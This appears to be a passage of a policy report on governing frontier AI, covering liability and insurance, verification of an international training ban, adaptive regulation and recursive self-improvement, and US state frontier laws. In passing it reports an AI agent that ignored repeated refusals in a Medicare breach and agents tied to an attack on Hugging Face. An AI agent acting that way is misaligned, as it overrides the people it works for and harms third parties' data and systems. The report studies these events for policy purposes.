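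Weil combines this with two other measures, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks. Developers would have to carry more insurance as their models gained dangerous capabilities, which would help them pay the awards. They would also face strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the law already makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions.

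American courts would have to change how they award punitive damages, which they usually reserve for reckless or malicious conduct. The Supreme Court has also indicated that the Constitution rarely permits punitive awards above nine times the compensation. If an incident in the example caused $100 million of harm, a $5 billion award would be 50 times the compensation. A legislature could authorise such awards, but the constitutional limit might still apply.

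Companies might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the risk of the large one. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would therefore base the award largely on how far preventing that type of incident also reduces the catastrophic risk. This is sensible in principle, but a judge would need an estimate of that reduction, which safety researchers may not be able to provide. The Medicare breach, in which an agent ignored repeated refusals, looks like a useful warning, but it caused so little damage that there might be no substantial claim to attach an award to.

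Weil acknowledges further limits in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI. Some uninsurable risks may not produce smaller incidents first. Liability also cannot sensibly make a leading laboratory pay for harm that occurs because its progress led rivals to hurry.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung conclude more broadly that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should mainly be a "gap-filler" until there is meaningful regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. He is right about the problem, and liability can give developers a reason to adopt safeguards that no regulator has thought of. But his opponents have the stronger case on the worst harms, because his remedy for them depends on courts setting enormous awards using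 probabilities that nobody can yet measure well.

### Signposts

Insurers' behaviour can show whether they understand the risk. A rise in exclusions is ambiguous, because insurers may be moving the risk into specialist policies. They did this with cyberattacks, which ordinary policies once covered by default. It would be more worrying if specialist insurers also withdrew, or if they charged careful and careless developers the same price, which would suggest that they could not tell the two apart.

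Court decisions take longer to appear, and when a case settles, no one learns what a judge or jury would have decided. The clearest signpost would be an appeal court ruling that a user's decision to act on a model's output generally breaks the chain of causation. If a series of cases failed because plaintiffs could not obtain a developer's logs, that would point instead to a tracing problem, which legislators could fix with different rules.

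Risky work may also move to companies with few assets to lose. A wealthy group could run its most dangerous projects through a small subsidiary, or buy models from a thinly funded startup. Regulators could look for this by comparing each model's capabilities with the assets of the legal entity responsible for it.

### Hedges

Compulsory insurance would make a poorly funded developer pay for more of the risk it creates. If an insurer could check the safeguard in the worked example and price the policy accordingly, the safeguard would cut the premium for full cover by $500 million a year, and the developer would buy it. If the insurer could not check, the developer in Shavell's model would take no care, because its premium would be the same either way. Full cover is also unavailable. With cover limited to Trout's figure of $20 billion, the safeguard would cut the premium by only $100 million,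 half the safeguard's cost.

Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate covering catastrophic risks, with cover from a specialised insurer or a mutual that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Governments could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude some companies that should be allowed to operate.

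Nuclear power offers a model for an industry fund. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, operators buy insurance for their own plants, and after a serious accident the whole industry contributes to a second layer of compensation. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting nuclear liability to AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic incidents and some near misses, so victims would not have to work out which company in a supply chain was to blame. Developers' liability would be capped, which makes insurance easier to arrange but again weakens the incentive to take precautions. In the worked example, a developer would decline the safeguard under any cap below $40 billion. However, a shared fund gives rivals a reason to watch one another, particularly if careless members have to contribute more.

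Requiring developers to keep logs would make harm easier to trace. In the worked example, raising the chance of tracing from 30% to just over 40% would be enough for a developer that could pay damages in full to buy the safeguard under strict liability. Developers would have to keep logs for longer than it takes to discover an incident. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the Medicare breach, so the evidence could have been lost under a rule that let companies delete agents' records after 30 days. Agents could also identify themselves when they contact outside systems, so victims could recognise them without the developer's help.

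Australia plans to make developers report incidents quickly and to create a regulator that can impose large penalties. Its government has also agreed to consider making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Shavell noted that the threat of prison can deter people too poor to be deterred by damages, though criminal penalties are costly to impose.

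For harms that no company could pay for, governments need rules that apply before the harm occurs, such as requirements to contain models during tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends changes to liability law but accepts that regulation must complement tort law, which acts only after harm has occurred. Rules that apply beforehand can require a safeguard regardless of how much money the developer has or how likely the harm is to be traced to it, but the regulator has to know which safeguards to require.

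## Could an international AI agreement be verified, and do states control what it covers?

An international agreement could put developers in rival countries under the same limits if states can verify one another's compliance and control the activities it covers. These are separate assumptions, because a government could sign in good faith and still break the agreement if a company hid a training run from it.

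### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) set out one of the most detailed proposals in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades.

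The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on the same scale. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both above the limit.

To enforce these limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep large groups of them in data centres that inspectors monitor. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a capability tenfold each year, after two years the same 16 chips could reproduce in 18 days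 a capability that had first taken 10^24 FLOP.

The draft therefore restricts research as well, banning work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without these restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

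A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Its members would use export controls and sanctions against states that stayed out, and could take stronger measures to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

The draft acknowledges drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Letting chips continue to exist also makes it easier for a state to break out of the agreement quickly. A state that expelled inspectors from a site with 200,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under four hours and reach 10^26 in about 15 days. Other governments might learn of the violation immediately and still be too late to stop it.

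### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments that would have to lead this coalition have agreed to much less. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the US had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

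Trump did not present this as a first step towards limits. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to China because he believed America was at least a year ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hopeful before the November summit and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

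The summit's clearest result was an understanding about human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be very hard to monitor because an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

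Trump also said both leaders wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him in Shenzhen opposing "any form of globalist regulation". It is not clear whether the separate AI exchange promised for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

These arrangements need much less verification than a ban on training:

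| Agreement | What each side has to verify |
|---|---|
| Incident channel | Nothing in advance, though each side relies on the other to report |
| Exchange of testing methods | Nothing, because each side can try the methods itself |
| Promise to test frontier models before wide release | Developers tested the models they released, and released no others |
| Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP | Known data centres did only permitted work, and no hidden ones exist |

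Even an incident channel depends on some state control. A government can pass on a warning only if its companies notice an incident and report it. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach 12 weeks late.

### What inspectors would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four checks:

1. Developers used their chips in the way they declared.
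2. The declared use followed the rules.
3. Known data centres did no large undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

A state can cheat by evading only one part of a verification system. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre, and inspectors would catch it only about 30% of the time.

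Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. The first uses security features inside the chips, the second uses taps on network cables, and the third uses external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states could get around the first three layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

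*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. The table covers the main mechanisms from both papers.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Declared chips are present | Exists |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Violations of any kind | Exists, with uncertain effectiveness |
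| Power monitoring | A large data centre is running | Exists for rough detection |
| Workload classification | Chips are training a model or doing something else | Exists for cooperative operators |
| Chip registry and software location checks | Who holds a chip and roughly where | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Secure modes in AI chips | A chip ran approved software | Exists commercially for single chips, but not for large training runs |
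| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a site matches the declaration | Design |
| Replaying parts of a training run | The declared training happened | Research protocols |
| Tamper-proof operation counters in chips | How much compute a chip used | Design, with no working prototype |
| Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic keys | Every party approved the run | Idea |

Some existing verification mechanisms would be weak against a determined state. Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic test against operators who disguise their work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared computation ran.

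Network taps may be the most promising of the unbuilt devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that compute a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An inspector can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. The operator cannot substitute innocent data, because its fingerprint would be different. The design also doesn't require a processor that both sides trust.

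Trust is a serious problem for verification mechanisms inside chips. China has little reason to trust an American chip to report on its data centres, and the United States would probably not trust one from Huawei. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes the alternatives. Cryptographic proofs do not require trust in the hardware, but they take a lot of computation. Replaying parts of a training run takes little computation but gives only statistical evidence.

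Chip-based mechanisms would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough, or about five and a half to eight years. Some versions would let an outside authority disable a chip remotely. States that import chips are likely to see this as a threat to their sovereignty, even if they accept inspections.

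### How much could stay hidden?

For illustration, suppose the world's AI chips are equivalent to 20 million H100s and inspectors account for 99% of them. The missing 1% is 200,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in

10^26 / (200,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 15 days

If the true stock were half as large, the run would take 29 days. But one owner is unlikely to hold all the missing chips. If they were all at one site, they would draw about 250 megawatts, not counting cooling, and that much power use is hard to hide.

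It is more useful to ask how few chips a cheating state would need if it was willing to wait 90 days:

| Training run | H100s needed | Share of 20 million | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.0016% | 0.4 megawatts |

Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding the largest of these sites but a poor chance of finding the smallest. Baker and colleagues cover only violations that use thousands of chips for several months, so even all six of their layers together might miss a training run just above the limit in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to verify but leave less room for error.

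The proposals also differ over how long a limit could last. Baker and colleagues think states probably cannot prevent violations at a fixed level of compute indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. A halt lasting decades would therefore depend on the research ban, which is probably the hardest to verify because much of the research needs few chips.

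### Do governments control what they would promise?

Governments have the most control over private laboratories. They can license large training runs, inspect data centres and punish companies that disobey. But a government can act only on what it finds out, and OpenAI itself took a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Baker and colleagues suggest making each government responsible for reporting violations on its territory. Other governments could assume that a government that promptly reported a company was not involved in the violation, while silence would suggest that it was.

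Researchers are harder to control. A government can stop funding a project or forbid publication, but people can work privately or move abroad. Courts in some countries might also strike down a broad research ban as a violation of free speech, leaving the government unable to meet its commitments under the agreement. Scher and colleagues point to existing restrictions on nuclear research, but governments largely created and funded that field, whereas private companies lead AI research and much of it is already public.

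Governments control their military sites but do not want foreigners inside, which makes an agreement hard to verify there. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that they may appear as governments recognise AI's strategic importance. An agreement that exempted military sites would give states an obvious place to do the banned work.

No government can recall model weights that people have already copied. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by restricting new training and allowing existing models to stay in use. But if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, an agreement would have to control inference too, which would be much more intrusive. Fine-tuning is also hard to police because, as Ansari notes, it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

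States that do not sign would limit how long the agreement could work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese pressure to persuade nearly every other country to join. This is plausible while a few companies make almost all advanced chips, but a country with its own supply would be much harder to pressure.

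### Where arms control comparisons fail

New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid the warheads' design. This is a useful precedent for AI inspectors, who would also have to check a rival's compliance without learning its secrets.

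The comparison with US-Soviet arms control fails because inspectors can count warheads, but a data centre used to train a banned model may look exactly like one used to answer customers' questions. The two governments also owned the missiles they agreed to limit, whereas private companies in many countries own AI chips.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which is a strong reason not to rely on promises alone. Frontier AI training is currently easier to detect than biological weapons work, because it needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, while a weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. That difference will shrink as the compute needed for dangerous models falls, and the ban on research already has much the same detection problem as the ban on biological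 weapons.

Ansari prefers the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can use equipment that could be tampered with, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That standard seems realistic for AI chips. But nuclear inspectors can also look for traces of uranium enrichment in environmental samples, whereas a training run may leave no evidence once someone deletes the records.

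### Signposts

The best sign that workload verification was ready would be a successful demonstration between parties that distrust each other. For example, an American and a Chinese operator could each declare what their chips were doing while experts from the other country tried to hide a training run in the declared work. A company's test of a device on its own chips would be much weaker evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from a single type of Nvidia chip, so current research is still far from a test on a large cluster.

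Once an agreement existed, refusing access to a site would be a clear warning, but the first refusal might sound reasonable. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. An AI agreement could set a deadline after which the other parties would treat any refusal as a violation, whatever the reason.

If more countries made advanced chips, an agreement would be harder to verify, and states that had not signed it would be harder to control. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023, according to Ansari. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is wrong, China could have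 a large supply of chips before verification features were ready to include in them. Large exports of competitive AI chips from a country outside the agreement would be a sign that verification and control were weakening.

### Hedges

Governments can begin with agreements that need little verification. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. As an intermediate step, each side could prove that a particular model had passed an agreed test, without having to rule out hidden data centres of its own. This would do little against a state determined to cheat, but it could reassure governments that mainly feared being the only ones to take precautions.

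States can also use "national technical means", such as satellites and other intelligence methods that do not need the other side's cooperation. Infrared images, for example, can reveal heat from an undeclared data centre. But governments may be reluctant to publish the evidence, because doing so could expose how they obtained it.

Research on verification is worth funding before anyone negotiates a treaty, because some of it is cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect demonstrating their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Governments could also ask manufacturers to include verification features in new chips now and leave them inactive until an agreement exists. Otherwise, negotiators might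 have to wait years for operators to replace old chips. To limit abuse, the design could require several governments to approve any use of the features.

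## Does step-by-step regulation have time to learn?

Step-by-step regulation, also called adaptive regulation, is appealing because governments can pass a light reporting law now and strengthen it later, while an inspection system for AI chips would take years to build. If an early guess such as a 10^26 FLOP threshold turns out to be wrong, governments can change it before much depends on it.

Aviation safety developed largely in this way. Investigators work out why an aircraft crashed, and regulators change the rules for similar aircraft. This works because a crash affects at most a few hundred people, everyone knows it has happened, regulators can ground the remaining planes, and designs stay in service for decades. Adaptive regulation of AI needs similar conditions:

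- Harms begin small, and someone notices them.
- People can reverse a mistake once they have seen it.
- Regulators can revise rules faster than the technology changes.

Events in 2026 somewhat support the assumption that harms begin small. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach both did limited damage and led to stronger safeguards or plans for them. But in both cases the people who could respond were slow to notice or act. Some mistakes, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, also can't be undone.

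### Fast, sudden and self-sustaining progress

The claim that AI moves too fast for regulators can mean several things, and they have different consequences.

If progress is fast but steady, regulators can cope by revising rules more often. The technology changes by about the same factor between revisions, so a schedule that works this year should also work next year.

Progress is sudden if the ability to cause harm jumps from one model to the next. This can happen even when the underlying skills improve smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. At 80% per step, it completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. At 90% this rises to 12%, at 95% to 36% and at 99% to 82%. A regulator that waited for successful attacks would see almost none and then many, but one that tested the individual steps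 would have had a warning.

Progress is self-sustaining if better AI speeds up AI research enough that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Suppose a capability first takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In the first 18 months it doubles 5.7 times, compared with 4.5 times at a steady pace, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. In the next 18 months it doubles 16 times. Shortages of chips or data would probably interrupt such growth, but a schedule for revising regulations that had seemed adequate could fail before anyone knew it needed changing.

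*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. AI research can begin to amplify itself before any speed-up is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification, so speed alone is poor evidence for or against self-amplification.

### How much changes in 18 months

Suppose again that amending the invented statute takes 18 months. About that much time passed between the Commerce Department's May 2025 announcement that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports worldwide, and its remote-access rule of November 2026.

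METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time, including those from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, are close to four months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year.

| Measure | Trend | Change over 18 months |
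|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, longer-term trend | Doubles every 7 months | 2.6 doublings, or about 6 times |
| Time horizon, recent trend | Doubles every 4 months | 4.5 doublings, or about 23 times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises 14–15 points a year | 21 to 22.5 points |

On the slower trend, an AI agent that could do a day's work at the start could do about six days' work by the time the amendment passed, and on the faster trend about a month's. The index would have risen in a straight line over the same period.

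These measures can describe the same models without contradiction. At recent rates, the time horizon doubles with roughly every five-point rise in the index, so equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiplications of the time horizon. Progress can therefore look incremental to a legislator who reads the index but not to one who reads the time horizon.

Regulators need to know how harm changes as a measure rises. If an agent's ability to damage a company's network depends on how long it can work without help, a 23-fold increase is alarming. If a biological attack depends mainly on practical laboratory skill, neither measure is much help in judging the risk. The danger from the 20-step cyberattack might stay almost flat for a year and then rise sharply, even if the index rose at its usual pace throughout. Regulators would learn more from a separate measure for each serious danger, although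 the newest models can be hard to measure at all, as METR's attempt to test GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

### Does harm arrive as quickly as capability?

The best-known case for patience is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, and treats the invention of methods, the development of products and their adoption as separate stages. Adoption can take decades because organisations have to change how they work, and it is especially slow where mistakes would be dangerous. Regulators would then have time to learn even if benchmark scores rose quickly.

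Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. They would strengthen defences and collect better evidence. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because this would create single points of failure.

Their argument is strong for harms that depend on adoption, such as hospitals relying on faulty diagnoses, but much weaker for harms that need only one user. A criminal can use a new model on the day it becomes available, and its developer can use it even earlier. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, had no customers. Resilience is also harder to achieve against biological attacks than against software flaws.

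The EU's delay to its rules on high-risk AI shows where slow adoption helps. These rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to National Law Review. Sixteen months is four doublings on the faster trend, but employers will change how they recruit more slowly than that. People may still suffer unfair decisions in the meantime. The delay also postpones learning, because regulators cannot find out how well a duty works until companies have to comply with it.

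### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Slow adoption would offer little protection if AI developers automated their own research. In early 2026, the Hyperdimensional newsletter article *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading American laboratory's "effective workforce" would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, mostly AI agents. If those agents could do years of research in a few months, regulators relying on annual reviews might discover a new danger long after it had appeared.

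The developers' own figures show rapid change inside their companies. Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, and that code output per person had grown to eight times its earlier level by 2026 (*RSI Is the New AGI*). Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August.

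These figures measure activity, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR tried a more direct test using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. Six AI models then tried to improve on the March 2026 record with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. Later models may do better, and the contest was a hard test because people had already found the easier improvements.

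Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what would have to be true for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their basic model combines two feedback loops:

total feedback = a + (b × c)

Here a is the effect of past algorithmic progress on the rate of further progress, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even without additional researchers or computing power. If it is below 1, the growth rate of progress falls unless companies keep adding researchers or computing power.

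For example, if a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Full automation of research would not guarantee acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find, or experiments may have to wait for scarce chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Even 9% per point compounds to about 3.5 times the productivity in a year when the index rises by 14.5 points. The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, who may overestimate the benefit or leave out work that has not become faster.

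Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect has been growing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also consider the possibility that AI will improve quickly at narrow research tasks without becoming much better at other work, which would limit the consequences outside the laboratories. Their result is a good reason not to assume that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, though it is a weak basis for a statute that must still work in five years.

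### Three years without new state rules

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws specifically targeting the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The override would have expired after three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office.

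At a December panel, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year term, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). METR's time horizon would grow about 35-fold in that time on the slower trend and about 500-fold on the faster one. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses and that companies need one national standard.

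How much the term matters depends on what federal regulators could do during it. If they could revise national rules every year, they could keep learning, and reports from different companies would be easier to compare. If Congress passed fixed duties and barred states from adding to them, nobody could respond quickly to a new danger. Legislators would also lose some evidence from state experiments. Illinois plans to require annual independent audits from 2028 (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026), but an override passed in 2027 could cancel that requirement before it took effect.

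The later *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would override a narrower set of state rules, those on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but the July text sets no expiry date for the override. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stricter state laws in force, although she had not released the full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The revision would fit adaptive regulation better, since states could respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it.

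### Signposts

A sustained doubling in the speed of AI research would be the clearest sign that regulators were running out of time. Researchers could measure how long developers take to achieve a fixed improvement in algorithmic efficiency, adjusting for growth in staff and computing power. A doubling that lasted a year would be much more informative than a single fast quarter. AI companies hold most of this data, so Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

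If serious harm occurred without smaller incidents first, it would undermine the assumption that regulators can learn from incidents. After any serious incident, investigators should search for earlier warnings. The Hugging Face attack had several, which suggests that people failed to notice or act on them. If investigators found none for an incident, better incident reporting would not have helped, and regulators would need to rely more on tests of the separate skills that an attack requires.

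Another signpost is a rule that is out of date before it takes effect. Two of the three speakers on the December panel doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. If the FRONTIER Act passed in December 2027, large developers would have until December 2028 to publish their safety frameworks, two and a half years after the bill's first draft. But legislatures may also rewrite laws for reasons other than new technology. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

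### Hedges

Legislators can grant powers before regulators need them. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the rules for safety frameworks at least once a year and update them where necessary. Its coverage thresholds are less adaptable, because officials could raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold but not lower it. They would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though such advances are a reason to lower the threshold.

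Expiry dates force legislators to look at a rule again, but the effect of letting it lapse depends on the rule. States regain their powers if an override of state laws lapses, while the public loses protection if safety duties lapse during a deadlock in Congress. A review date may be safer for those duties, especially if an independent body has to publish its findings and the regulator has to respond. Reviews also have to be frequent. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed federal charters for AI companies would last ten years, so her plan would have to rely on its testing requirements and emergency shutdown powers to deal with anything new during that time.

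Emergency powers can let regulators act between reviews. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and could be issued without advance notice if the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. These time limits would protect developers from an indefinite ban based on old evidence, but the power is useful only if officials notice the danger in time.

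Developers and governments can also put off steps they cannot reverse. A developer could offer a new model through a service it controls for several months before publishing the weights, and a government could keep manual controls for a power grid while it tests an AI system. Waiting means that outside researchers get the weights later and the government pays for two systems, but the developer and the government can still correct mistakes they find.

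## Will there be only a few developers to regulate?

Regulators can learn about AI more quickly if they have only a few companies to watch. California, New York and Illinois apply most of the duties in their frontier AI laws only to a handful of large developers, which assumes that the most serious dangers will come from those companies.

Regulating only the largest developers spares start-ups paperwork and lets an agency with a small expert staff look closely at each company. These developers have also been easy to find because their training runs need so many resources, though Caputo (2025) warns that this may change if progress stops depending on ever larger pre-training runs.

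New York and Illinois make large developers identify themselves. In New York, a large developer may not operate without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force with grace period*. It must renew the statement every two years and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it does not comply. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a year of penalties would be less than 0.1% of revenue. Illinois requires a disclosure from 1 January 2027, and safety frameworks and audits a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. These registries give officials a contact at each covered company, but a developer outside the definition has no reason to register.

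### Who the definitions cover

California's SB 53 has two tiers (AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only a "large frontier developer", which with its affiliates has more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send California summaries of its assessments of internal use.

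New York replaced a definition based on compute with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figure for Illinois.

Anthropic's thresholds come from a framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company says its draft federal bill represents the framework's proposals.

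| Rule | Models covered | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | No minimum |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | No minimum for basic duties, over $500 million in revenue for the rest |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Much as in California | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
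| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development |

The next table applies these definitions to four kinds of developer.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California | New York and Illinois | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial laboratory | Covered | All duties | All duties | Covered |
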